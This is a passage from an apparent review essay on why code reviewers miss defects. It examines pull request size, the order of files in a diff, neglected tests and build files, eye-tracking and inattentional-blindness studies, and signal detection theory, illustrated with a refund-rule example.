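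The rule has since gained some doubtful support. An online textbook chapter on modern code review states that 66% to 75% of all defects are detected in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines, and credits a study of 212,687 pull requests in 82 open-source projects. Even if that percentage is correct, it depends on how common pull requests of that length are. If most pull requests were that long, most of the detected defects would come from them, even if reviewers missed nine out of ten. The abstract of *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale* gives the same numbers of pull requests and projects, but it describes using language models to score pull request quality, which is a different task from checking how many known defects people found.

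The experiment by Baum and colleagues still supports the direction of the rule, that reviewers find a smaller share of defects in larger changes. The researchers had planted the defects, so they knew what there was to find. But the experiment doesn't support a boundary at 200 or 400 lines. Reviewers found 35% of the defects in both the 233-line and the 490-line change, and the experiment included no change between 31 and 233 lines, where much of the fall may take place.

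### How fast is too fast?

Smart Bear also recommended a speed limit, which AgileConnection puts at 400 to 500 lines an hour. AgileConnection adds that above 1,000, the reviewer probably "isn't actually looking at the code at all". But reviewers in the later experiment covered the 490-line change at about 1,230 lines an hour and still reported a third of its defects, including swaps they could find only by comparing two places in the code.

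The evidence for the limit was that reviews faster than 450 lines an hour had a below-average defect density 87% of the time, according to mikeconley.ca. But 61% of all reviews found no defects, which put them below the average density of 32 whatever their speed. The 87% should therefore be compared with a baseline of at least 61%, not 50%. The remaining difference could mean that hurried reviewers miss defects, or that reviewers move quickly through simple code that has few of them.

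Two other findings from Cisco are hard to reconcile with the graph of defect density against review size. The analysts saw no clear relation between the size of a review and how many lines people read per hour, and they described the number of defects found per hour as roughly constant across sizes. Dividing defects per hour by lines per hour gives defects per line, so if neither rate changed with size, density should not have changed either. The conflict may come from loose measurement, since the only evidence for a constant defect rate was that 94% of reviews stayed below 20 defects an hour. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers read large changes faster and found fewer defects per hour in them, 9.5 compared with 15.7.

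### Newer measurements with known bugs

Project records offer far larger samples than any experiment, but few of them establish what a reviewer could have found. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests and found that later bug fixes were least common after pull requests with around ten files. However, they inferred bugs from the next change to each file and do not claim that these labels are ground truth.

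A benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer. It contains 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The median pull request changed 189 lines. The researchers gave each one to AI reviewers, systems that read a diff and comment on it, without telling them that it contained a bug. A panel of language models then judged whether any comment identified the bug. The researchers also checked 40 pairs of pull request and bug by hand, and judged 37 to be real bugs that a reviewer could have detected.

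AI reviewers were less likely to find a bug in a larger diff. After adjusting for the kind of bug, the programming language, the AI model and other factors, Yang and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.591 for each standard deviation increase in diff size. A bug with a 50% chance of detection would have a 37% chance in a diff one standard deviation larger. They measured size on a logarithmic scale, so each standard deviation multiplies the length of the diff instead of adding a fixed number of lines. Detection was even less likely in diffs that mixed several kinds of material, such as source code, tests and configuration. These are associations in existing code, and large pull requests may contain bugs that are harder to find in ways the adjustments missed.

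We cannot use the same benchmark to estimate how often people find bugs in large diffs. Yang and colleagues state that humans alone caught 50%, but this follows from how they chose the cases. About half were bugs that a human reviewer had pointed out before the merge, and the rest had escaped review.

AI reviewers' detection rate also fell as diffs grew. Because software doesn't get bored or impatient, this suggests that larger diffs are harder to review for reasons beyond human haste. It isn't proof, because AI reviewers also stop after a limited amount of work. Half of one leading model's reviews ended within 17 steps, while half of the best-performing model's ended within 35.

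## Which parts of a large diff receive the least attention?

Reviewers comment least on files near the end of the list, on tests, and on the files that control how a program is built. Comments are an imperfect sign of attention, but an experiment with two planted defects also suggests that reviewers pay less attention to files near the end. Reviewers found one of the two defects 61% of the time when its file came first and 36% when it came last.

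GitHub and most similar tools list changed files alphabetically by path, so the order depends on the names of files and folders rather than their contents. In the online shop, `orders/email.py` comes before `orders/refund.py`, and a folder called `workers` would come near the end of almost any diff.

### The same defect in the first file and in the last

In an experiment by Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (*First Come First Served*, 2022), 106 people reviewed a Java change in a browser. The change had five files of 44 to 63 lines each. The instructions were to review as usual and did not mention defects. The researchers planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped those two files for 50 of the participants. They renamed the files so that everyone saw them in alphabetical order.

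One of the defects was a missed corner case in a shop's discount rules. In simplified form:

```java
// Customers at level 2 to 4 receive a 10% discount.
if (membershipLevel > 2 && membershipLevel < 5) {
    discountRate = 0.1;
}
```

A customer at level 2 should get the discount but doesn't. This is almost the same mistake as the refund edit, except that the correct rule appears in a comment just above the code. The other defect was a missing `break`, the instruction that ends one branch of a Java `switch` statement. Without it, the program calculates the cost of shipping to the UK, then continues into the default branch and doubles the result.

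| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missed corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the corner case is too large to be explained by chance, but chance could explain the difference for the missing `break`. Thirty participants found neither defect in the change, which was about 250 lines long.

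Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the corner-case defect takes more effort to find than the missing `break`. A reviewer can recognise a missing `break` by its shape, and one participant who found it had learned to check every `switch` after making the same mistake at work. To find the corner-case defect, a reviewer has to work out what the condition does and compare it with the comment, and may stop doing so towards the end of the review. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish that position matters less for the missing `break`. Its detection rate also fell, by nine percentage points, and the data are compatible with an effect as strong as the one for the corner case.

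The software also recorded which files were on the screen. On average, the first file was visible for 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09, although they were nearly the same length. Some of the extra time may not reflect careful reading, because reviewers also have the first file open while they orient themselves.

After showing participants both defects, the researchers asked whether position had affected their ability to find them. About 73% said no for the corner case and 76% for the missing `break`. Fregnan and colleagues take this as a mismatch between what developers believe and what influences them. That may be too harsh, since each participant had seen only one order and couldn't compare it with another. And if a late position never helps reviewers find a defect, it changed the result for only about one in four of them, the difference between 61% and 36%, so most of those who said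 no could have been right about themselves.

### What "64% lower odds" means

In the paper's main result, reviewers had 64% lower odds of finding the corner case when its file came last. The odds fell from 1.55 (34 found it and 22 missed it) to 0.56 (18 found it and 32 missed it). The probability of finding it fell from 61% to 36%, a relative drop of 41%.

Other researchers have since quoted the figure as a change in probability. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Breaking the Alphabet*, write that developers were 64% less likely to detect defects in the last file. If that were true, only 22% would have found the corner case there. They also write that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected, and repeat this in *Does Order Matter?*. This second claim is close to the correct figure of 69%, but only by coincidence. Both claims leave out the missing `break`, so they present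 a result for one defect as a result for bugs in general.

### Comments thin out down the list

Before the experiment, Fregnan and colleagues collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects on GitHub. Only 26,685 of them (12%) had any review comments from a person. In those, files further down the list tended to have fewer comments, with a correlation of −0.20, or −0.15 in the first version of each change.

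Later files might get fewer comments because they are shorter or more often tests, so the researchers adjusted for the number of lines added and deleted, whether the file was a test, and how many people commented. For pull requests with three to ten files, the coefficients imply that the odds of receiving any comment were roughly a quarter lower for a file at the bottom of the list than for a similar file at the top. A test file had about half the odds of an ordinary source file, so a file's contents may matter more than its position.

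Part of the pattern may not reflect inattention, since a reviewer who sees the same problem in four files may comment on the first and expect the author to fix the rest. This probably accounts for little of the pattern, because Fregnan and colleagues found it in only eight of the 100 pull requests they read.

Code reviews at the software company JetBrains show a similar but weaker pattern. Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, examined 9,475 reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, the company's programming tool, and found a correlation of −0.12 between a file's position and its comments. Every review in the sample had at least one comment, yet on average only 1.71 of the 14.82 changed files drew one.

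Bagirov and colleagues also tested whether listing the files with the most changed lines first would bring the commented files nearer the top, and found that it did slightly. The test probably understates the benefit, because the reviewers had worked from an alphabetical list, and its order had already influenced where they commented. However, sorting by changed lines could be worse than alphabetical order for catching a defect in a small change, because a file with one altered character would go to the very end.

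### Do more bugs escape from later files?

Rahman and colleagues used later changes to the code to look for effects of file order on missed bugs. They studied pull requests from 182 projects, containing 756,814 changed files that programmers later changed again. They counted a review as having missed a bug in a file if the next pull request to change that file did so in a commit (a saved set of edits) whose message contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "crash". By this count, 56.7% of files listed first had a missed bug, rising to 61.5% of those listed thirtieth.

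This measure can attribute a bug to the wrong pull request. Suppose that a week after the refund edit, someone adds a line to `refund.py` to record each refund, and a month later a customer complains and a programmer repairs the thirty-day rule. The method would attribute the bug to the harmless pull request that added the line, and record the faulty one as clean. It would also count the repair of a five-year-old bug against whoever last reviewed the file. The researchers checked 384 commit messages by hand, which supports their way of recognising bug fixes but doesn't establish that the bug came from the previous pull request.

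The overall rate of 57% may also overstate how often reviewers let a bug through in a file. It leaves out files that nobody changed again, and programmers often return to a file because something in it is broken.

Even if the study's measure is accepted, the effect of position is tiny. The files that counted as buggy had an average position of 8.95, and the others 8.58. The correlation was 0.022, so position explains about 0.05% of the variation. Part of the effect may come from the size of the pull request, because only one with at least thirty files has a thirtieth position. The researchers did not adjust for how complex each file was or how often people changed it. They argue that a small effect can add up over thousands of reviews, which is true if the effect is real. But with a measure this loose, a difference of five percentage points could easily come from something else, so the study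 adds little to the evidence from the experiment.

In Rahman and colleagues' data, the rate of later bug fixes was oddly low for pull requests with ten files, at 35.1%, compared with about 60% for those with two or three files and for those with more than twenty. They suggest that a medium-sized change gives reviewers enough context without overloading them. But we would expect that to produce a smaller drop, so the result may instead reflect a quirk of the data, such as a project that regularly produces one kind of ten-file change. Rahman and colleagues do not recommend aiming for ten files, and this evidence is too weak to justify doing so.

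The same study found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of any given file receiving a comment by 8.7%. This is an effect of the number of files, not their order. It compounds, so ten more files would lower the odds by about 60%. If 30% of the files in a small pull request received comments, about 15% would in one with ten more files. Some of this is arithmetic, because a reviewer who writes three comments on every change will cover a smaller share of the files in a large one.

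### Reviewers who choose their own order

Of the 1,355 developers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 42.4% said they review files in the order listed. Others start with the files they consider most important, as 30% of GitHub users reported, or read related files together. Only 10.2% of those who gave an opinion called alphabetical order optimal. Some respondents said they are tired by the time they reach the end of the list, and that important files there are easy to miss. One admitted to skipping files when too tired.

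Rahman and colleagues report that 63.9% of surveyed reviewers were concerned that the default file order might cause them to miss bugs. This figure needs careful interpretation because most of these reviewers had answered "maybe" when asked whether file order had ever affected their ability to detect bugs. Only about 8% answered "yes", both among those who review files in alphabetical order and among those who don't.

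The times of reviewers' comments make it easier to establish what reviewers do. *Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) studied 23,241 pull requests. In 44.6% of them, the reviewer at some point commented on a file and then on one higher up the list. A single step back was enough to count, so this doesn't mean that nearly half of reviewers ignore the default alphabetical order. The more files a reviewer comments on, the more chances there are for a step back, and someone who commented on ten files in random order would almost always step back at least once.

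The location of the first comment is more informative. Among reviews that did not follow alphabetical order and had comments on three files, 77% started with a file other than the alphabetically first of the three, close to the roughly 80% expected from random order. Among those with comments on ten files, only 49% did, compared with an expected 90%. Bouraffa and colleagues suggest that reviewers fall back on the default order in larger reviews.

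Of the reviews that were not in alphabetical order, 20.6% went from the largest change to the smallest, and 17.6% began with the files most similar to the title and description. These percentages include reviews that matched an order by chance, which is common when a reviewer comments on only two files. Both patterns almost disappeared in larger reviews.

Reviewers who left the alphabetical order commented on a slightly larger share of files (42.1%) than those who followed it (39.0%). Bouraffa and colleagues take this as a reason for tools to support other orders. But commenting on more files could instead be why reviewers left the order, since someone who comments on more files is more likely to return to an earlier one at least once.

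Choosing which files to read first may even make an unannounced edit harder to find. In alphabetical order, such an edit is as likely to be near the top as any other. But in a pull request about delivery dates, a reviewer who starts with the files that match the description, or with those that seem most important to the change, will reach an unannounced edit to `refund.py` last. Nobody has tested this directly, but it follows from the purpose of those orders.

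### Tests and build files

Reviewers neglect tests, the code that runs a program and checks its results, mainly when there is something else to read, according to *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 68,892 pull requests with at least one reviewer comment, from six large projects. *Code Review of Build System Specifications* (Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh, 2023) makes a similar comparison for build files, which specify how to turn source code into a working program and which outside components it needs. It covers 502,931 changes from two open-source communities, Qt and Eclipse.

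| Share receiving comments | Changed together with production code | Production code in those changes | Changed alone | Production code changed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests (Sun and colleagues) | 26.7% | 35.9% | 38.1% | 39.3% |
| Build files (Nejati and colleagues) | 7.2% | 14.2% | 5.9% | 16.6% |

The two rows are not comparable because Nejati and colleagues included changes that nobody commented on. In both rows, production code means the code that does the program's work. Tests get almost as many comments as production code when the pull request contains only tests, but clearly fewer when it contains both. Build files get fewer comments than production code whether they appear alone or alongside it.

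These percentages don't account for the size of the edits. A new version number in a build file leaves less to discuss than a new function, so some of the lack of comments may be reasonable, but there are signs that not all of it is. The share of build-file comments that pointed out defects was 16 to 21 percentage points higher than earlier studies had found for production code or tests. Eight of the nine developers whom Nejati and colleagues interviewed said that their coworkers lacked interest in build systems or knowledge of them. A single configuration mistake can also be very expensive. Nejati and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in less than an hour after an incorrect setting reactivated old code.

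A faulty test does harm indirectly, by letting a defect in other code go undetected. If the shop had a test that checked whether customers could get a refund on day thirty, the edit from `<=` to `<` would make it fail, and someone would notice. But if the same diff also changed the test to day twenty-nine, everything would pass, and the evidence would be in a test file, which reviewers discuss less. Spadini and colleagues, whose earlier study Sun and colleagues repeated, found that test files were no less prone to defects than production files.

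Automatic testing may make reviewers less inclined to look at tests. The share of test files with comments dropped immediately after two of the six projects, Pandas and Spark, adopted GitHub Actions, a service that can run a project's tests on every pull request. In three others, reviewers had rarely commented on tests to begin with. In the editor VS Code, only 236 of 24,796 review comments were about tests. Sun and colleagues found no significant shift in attention from tests to production code across all six projects, but they did find one when they excluded VS Code. The effect of automation seems to depend heavily on the project.

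Reading tests first might help reviewers find defects in them. Bouraffa and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 93 developers. Those who started with the tests found more of the defects in the tests than the others did, and the same share of the defects in production code. When reviewers choose the order themselves, most comment on production code first.

### Collapsed, generated and missing code

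Review tools also hide parts of a diff. GitHub's page displays at most 300 files, according to Bouraffa and colleagues, so a reviewer who relies on it never sees the rest of a larger change. It also collapses large files until the reviewer opens them, and even a skilled reviewer cannot notice a faulty edit in a file that stays closed.

How often reviewers leave collapsed files closed is much less clear. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, only 2.8% of reviewers named the tools as a main difficulty, and the complaints about collapsed files come from that group. Reviewers also hide files on purpose. One said a private tool at work let them filter out tests, styles and documentation to concentrate on the core logic. This saves effort, but it hides files by type, before the reviewer knows what changed in them.

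Generated files, which a program writes, are obvious candidates for skipping. Respondents complained of having to get past them, and past trivial edits, to reach the changes that mattered. Skipping them is sensible as long as their contents came from the generator. A reviewer who never opens the file can't notice a line that someone added by hand, unless another check regenerates the file and compares the two versions.

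Code that should have changed but didn't is even harder to notice, because the diff doesn't show it. In the survey, 21.8% of reviewers said they struggled to check whether a change was complete. If the shop did decide to shorten its refund period and the author updated `refund.py` but forgot the help page, the diff would not list the help page, so the reviewer would have to remember that it exists.

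## Why can a reviewer look at a faulty line and not notice it?

Looking at a line and recognising that it is wrong are separate steps, and people often look at a fault without recognising it. In an eye-tracking study, 21 programmers searched for known bugs, and those who gave a wrong answer had often looked directly at the faulty line.

The reasons are less clear. Experiments on code support two explanations: some defects require a reviewer to keep more code in mind than they can, and reviewers overlook kinds of faults they aren't looking for. In other kinds of search, psychologists have found that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. This probably affects code review too, but nobody seems to have tested it there.

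### The first read-through

Eye trackers record fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Researchers disagree on how long a fixation must last. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), a study of people reviewing code labelled as AI-written, uses a minimum of 200 milliseconds, while other studies count anything over 50 or 80.

In 2006, Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues tracked the eye movements of five graduate students as they each reviewed six C programs of 12 to 23 lines (*Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers’ Eye Movement*). The researchers told the students what each program was meant to do and that it contained exactly one logical defect. One program was supposed to add up the numbers from 1 to n, but its loop tested `i < n` instead of `i <= n`, the same mistake as in the refund edit.

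The students tended to read the whole program quickly before concentrating on parts of it, looking at 72.8% of the lines in the first 30% of the review. Uwano and colleagues called this first reading the scan, and found that students who cut it short took up to two and a half times the average time to find the defect. The researchers suggest that reviewers who scan carefully identify more suspicious lines to check, while those who scan hastily get stuck on lines that don't contain the defect.

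Sharif, Falcone and Maletic repeated the experiment in 2012 and also found that people who scanned for longer spotted the defect sooner, according to *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018). But the experts in their study scanned for less time than the novices and still did better, so scan length can't be what makes someone a good reviewer.

These results are mostly about speed. Uwano's students kept going until they found the defect or five minutes had passed, and the program was so short that they were unlikely to leave the faulty line unread. The later interviews are more informative about misses. The students made only general remarks about strategy when the researchers asked what they had been thinking, but gave specific answers when shown a replay of their eye movements. One had not checked a loop's condition, and another had assumed that some input code was correct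 because it was written in a typical way. These are only a few remarks, and people can invent reasons after the event, but they describe how a reviewer might look at `age < 30` and move on.

### Looked at but not recognised

*Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs* (Smith, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that programmers look at faults without recognising them. The researchers gave 21 programmers, mostly students with some professional experience, reports of bugs in three real programs. The bugs were mistakes in how a program reserves, uses or releases memory. Participants had up to 30 minutes to find the lines responsible for each bug by reading the code, without running it.

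Participants named the right line for the right reason in about 18% of attempts, or about 38% if answers that came close are included. In the unsuccessful attempts, participants had often fixated at least briefly on a line that would have been a correct answer but did not report it.

Successful participants returned to the same code more often. About 59% of their fixations were on a piece of code that they looked at more than once, compared with 51% for the others. They did not look at significantly more lines, and their fixations were not longer on average. One participant who found a bug in the database program Redis looked at the faulty line after about seven minutes, read other code for another eleven, and then gave the answer. Another looked at the relevant lines more briefly and answered wrongly.

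Reviewers may reread a line because they already suspect it, so the link between rereading and finding faults doesn't show that rereading more would help. Some participants also did better than others throughout, so part of the difference may come from skill rather than from how they read.

Daydreaming probably does not explain most of the failures. Every five minutes, participants answered an on-screen prompt about what they had just been thinking about, and in 91% of the answers they said they were focused on the task. Being paid $100 an hour may have led them to exaggerate their concentration, but probably not enough to account for a failure rate this high.

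The participants also knew that there was a bug, and the report described its symptoms. A reviewer who looks at the refund edit has neither advantage, and so has less reason to stop there. But a diff narrows the search to the changed lines, whereas these programs had between 50,000 and 1.4 million lines.

*Challenging the Eye-Mind Link Hypothesis* (Lopez, 2025) reports a similar result for 30 students looking for errors in Java exercises. Maps of where they looked were nearly the same for students who found the error and those who missed it. This adds little evidence, because the statistical test appears to compare squares of the screen rather than students, and it showed a difference between the groups in two of the three exercises.

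Reviewers never look at some lines. In the study by Smith and colleagues, a typical participant looked at 23 functions (named blocks of code) for each bug but spent three quarters of their fixations on five or six. Reviewers are more likely to skip lines in large diffs, especially in the last files in the list, as Fregnan and colleagues found. No study of code review seems to have measured the share of missed defects that were in lines nobody looked at.

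### Faults that look normal

Psychologists call the second kind of failure a "looked but failed to see" error. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of missing a repeated word in a carefully proofread email.

An experiment with photographs suggests that people are less likely to recognise an edit when it fits its surroundings. In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) showed 59 people photographs, most of which an AI system had edited, and asked whether each one was altered. In one photograph, the system had replaced a dog with either a cat (a plausible edit) or a toaster (an implausible one). People looked longer at large edits than at small ones, but about equally long at plausible and implausible edits of the same size. They were still more likely to accept the plausible edits as genuine after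 looking at them. The eye tracking used ordinary webcams, so it was imprecise.

Like the cat, the refund edit doesn't look out of place, because both `<` and `<=` are ordinary in an `if` statement. A line that logs a password looks odd to any reviewer who has been warned about that mistake, but a wrong boundary looks odd only to a reviewer who knows the right one.

In one theory of search from radiology, an expert first takes in the whole image and compares it with what is normal, then inspects whatever seems unusual. If code reviewers work the same way, they won't reread a fault that seems normal the first time. Hauser, Grabinger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Eye Movements in C++*, tested whether the theory fits code by having 34 people review eight short samples, two of which had no error. Participants made fewer fixations per second as the experiment went on. The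 researchers interpret this as a change from scanning to detailed inspection, but it could also be tiredness.

Hauser and colleagues found that more experienced participants caught more of the errors, with a correlation of 0.62. In the security experiments by Braz and colleagues, years of professional experience made no reliable difference. These results may not conflict, because Hauser and colleagues compared mostly undergraduates with professionals and doctoral students, and recruited some of these experts at a meeting of C++ enthusiasts. Their result may mean only that people have to learn a language before they can see what is wrong in it.

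### Keeping several pieces of code in mind

A reviewer who understands each line may still miss a delocalized defect, because finding it requires combining information from different parts of the code. People do this with working memory, which holds information briefly while they use it. If limited working memory is one reason reviewers miss defects, people with more of it should find more delocalized defects but have little advantage in finding other defects.

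Baum and colleagues found this in their experiment with three changes to a text editor. After the reviews, 45 participants took a test in which they memorised letters and did arithmetic between them. The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare the test scores with the number of defects each person had found. Tau is calculated from every possible pair of participants. It is 1 if the person with the better memory score found more defects in every pair, 0 if that happened in half the pairs, and −1 if it happened in none.

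| Defects | Kendall's tau with memory score |
|---|---|
| Delocalized | 0.24 |
| All others | −0.01 |
| All defects together | 0.05 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.24 would mean that the person with the better memory found more delocalized defects in 62% of pairs and fewer in 38%. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong in about 2% of such experiments.

The effect is modest but not trivial. After adjusting for time spent, how often people reviewed code and where they took part, scoring ten points higher on the 50-point memory test was associated with finding about 0.9 more of the six delocalized defects. In the same model, about 40 extra minutes of reviewing was associated with the same gain. Half of the participants scored 45 or more, so the test could barely distinguish among the best, and the true relationship may be somewhat stronger.

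Baum and colleagues describe a good memory as apparently necessary but not sufficient for finding many delocalized defects, because some people with high memory scores found few. Memory also can't supply facts that the reviewer has never read, such as a refund policy that appears only outside the diff.

For defects visible in one place, the correlation with working memory was almost exactly zero. Working memory therefore does little to explain why a reviewer would miss the corner-case defect in the membership discount, where the rule was in a comment just above the faulty line.

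### Looking for something else

In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers found far more vulnerabilities when they were told to look for security problems. Radiologists show a similar effect. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of brain scans from 60 patients known to have lesions. Radiologists doing routine readings found lesions in 39 patients (65%). Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients (93%).

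People concentrating on a task can fail to notice even a large, fully visible object if they don't expect it. This is called inattentional blindness. In one experiment, people counted how often a team passed a basketball, and about half of them failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013), in *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, tried this with experts. They asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths, and put a picture of a gorilla into the last set of scans. It was 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists (83%) did not report it. More than half of those who missed it had looked directly at it. (Deng gives the figure as 83% of radiologists looking at the gorilla without reporting it, which merges the two results.)

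Experts can miss important things as well as irrelevant ones. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and 33 of them failed to report a large breast mass in the last scan. Ignoring something irrelevant, such as a gorilla in a medical scan, may be a sign of skill. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print, and they suggest that experts are better at filtering out what doesn't matter.

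How well inattentional blindness applies to code review depends on how strictly we define it. Hults and colleagues require that the object be entirely unexpected and that people can do their main task without finding it. By that definition, a reviewer who is looking for defects and misses one has not shown inattentional blindness, because the reviewer expects defects. Nearly all experiments on code review so far fall outside the definition for the same reason.

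An unannounced edit fits the definition of inattentional blindness better. A reviewer checking whether emails show the right delivery date has no reason to think about refunds. Even so, most reviewers know that authors sometimes include changes they don't mention, so the edit isn't as unexpected as a gorilla. Researchers could test for inattentional blindness in code by adapting an experiment with physicians. *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) asked them to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which had something unexpected hidden in it. For some physicians, it was a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. Researchers could put a similar line in a diff and then ask reviewers whether they saw anything strange, which would measure noticing without relying on defects.

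The strict definition matters because the two kinds of failure may need different remedies. Working memory and similar abilities predict how well people divide their attention between things they expect, but a meta-analysis of 38 articles, cited by Hults and colleagues, found that they hardly predict who notices something unexpected. If reviewers miss unannounced edits because of inattentional blindness, choosing cleverer reviewers won't help much, but adding a second reviewer with a different task might.

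### Can one fault hide another?

Radiologists who have found one abnormality are less likely to notice others in the same image. They may feel they have done the job and stop searching. A code reviewer who has found a formatting mistake in the email file could also stop searching before reaching the refund file.

There is little evidence from code, and some of it points against the pattern seen in radiology. Some reviewers in the 2021 security experiment said they had confused the ordinary bug with the vulnerability, which fits that pattern, but they had been told to search for one specific target. A 2020 experiment by Spadini and colleagues tested whether an earlier reviewer's comment primes the next reviewer to notice one kind of bug at the expense of others. Reviewers who saw such a comment were not worse at finding other types of defect.

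That is reassuring for teams whose reviewers see one another's comments. But reviewers who find a defect themselves may behave differently, because finding it may make them feel finished in a way that reading someone else's comment doesn't. It may also encourage them to keep looking. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often people find a particular defect in diffs with and without an easier one.

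### Rare faults

Most visual search experiments include a target in about half of the images. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when few images contain one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, which summarises this and later work, reports that untrained people can miss 40% of targets or more when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. It also reports miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but these are weaker evidence for an effect of rarity because real tumours and weapons can be hard to see even when they are common.

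The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was to insert bursts of images in which targets were common and to tell people how they had done. This also made them report more targets that weren't there.

Signal detection theory treats each decision as a judgement about uncertain evidence, and it explains why finds and false alarms can rise together. Suppose a reviewer gives every edit a suspicion score and reports those above a threshold. Faulty edits score higher on average, but the scores overlap because some correct edits look odd and some faulty ones look fine. Lowering the threshold can therefore increase both.

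Two numbers describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of faulty and sound edits, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that the reviewer needs stronger evidence before reporting. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, then:

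```text
hit rate         = Φ( d′/2 − c)
false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)
```

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The hit rate is the share of faulty edits that the reviewer reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound edits that the reviewer reports as faulty.

For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0, the hit rate is Φ(0.75), or 77%, and the false alarm rate is Φ(−0.75), or 23%. If the reviewer becomes more reluctant to flag edits and c rises to 0.75, the hit rate falls to Φ(0), or 50%, and the false alarm rate to Φ(−1.5), or 7%. The reviewer now misses half of the faults instead of about a quarter, although their ability to tell faulty edits from sound ones hasn't changed.

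Researchers can also calculate d′ and c from a reviewer's hit rate and false alarm rate. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) and c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], where z is the inverse of Φ. Both need the false alarm rate, so researchers cannot tell from a detection rate alone whether a reviewer was unable to recognise faults or was reluctant to report them.

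### Why caution makes sense when faults are rare

A reviewer who wants to do well should raise the threshold for flagging a line as faults become rarer. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best threshold depends on how common faults are, how sensitive the reviewer is, and the relative benefits and harms of the possible outcomes.

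In a simple version that counts only the harm from mistakes, β is the number of sound edits per faulty edit, divided by the number of false alarms that would do as much harm as one miss. A score exactly at the threshold is e^(d′c) times as likely to come from a faulty edit as from a sound one. The reviewer should set the threshold where this ratio equals β, which gives c = ln(β)/d′. The table shows the results for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5.

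| Edits that are faulty | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| 25% | 1 | 0.73 | 51% | 7% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.06 | 1% | Below 0.1% |
| 1% | 20 | 1.07 | 38% | 3% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 77% | 23% |

If one edit in a hundred is faulty and a false alarm is as bad as a miss, this reviewer should report almost nothing and will find only 1% of the faults. Few teams would say that a missed fault is no worse than a false alarm. But the reviewer sees a colleague's annoyance at a false alarm immediately, while a missed fault may cause problems for someone else months later.

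Asking the reviewer to be more suspicious increases false alarms. In the last row, a reviewer checking 100 edits with one fault would raise about 23 false alarms and still miss the fault nearly a quarter of the time. Better knowledge can increase hits while reducing false alarms. With a d′ of 3 and a c of 0, the same formulas give a hit rate of 93% and a false alarm rate of 7%. For the refund edit, a comment that states the policy could provide that knowledge.

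Some findings about code review suggest that reviewers differ in their thresholds. A few participants in the 2021 security experiment saw the SQL injection but didn't report it because they weren't sure. Among the 30 developers hired for the 2013 study, those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. But the theory assumes that the reviewer has examined the edit. A reviewer who hasn't looked at a line has no evidence about it, so lowering the threshold won't help them find it.

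### Has anyone tested rare defects in code?

No published experiment seems to vary how common defects are and measure how many of them reviewers find. The closest work, *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), compares reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. Because every case in it has a defect, it can't show how a long run of sound changes affects a reviewer.

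Code review experiments contain far more faults than ordinary work does. If reviewers miss rare faults more often, as people do when searching images for rare targets, these experiments all overstate how often reviewers find defects at work.

A direct test would be simple to design. Two groups would review the same twenty short changes. One group's set would have defects in ten changes, including the last, and the other's would have a defect only in the last. Researchers would compare how often each group found the defect in the last change. But people spent 8.5 minutes on the small change in the experiment by Baum and colleagues. At that rate, twenty reviews would take nearly three hours, and each person in the second group would provide only one result.

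### Where code differs from images

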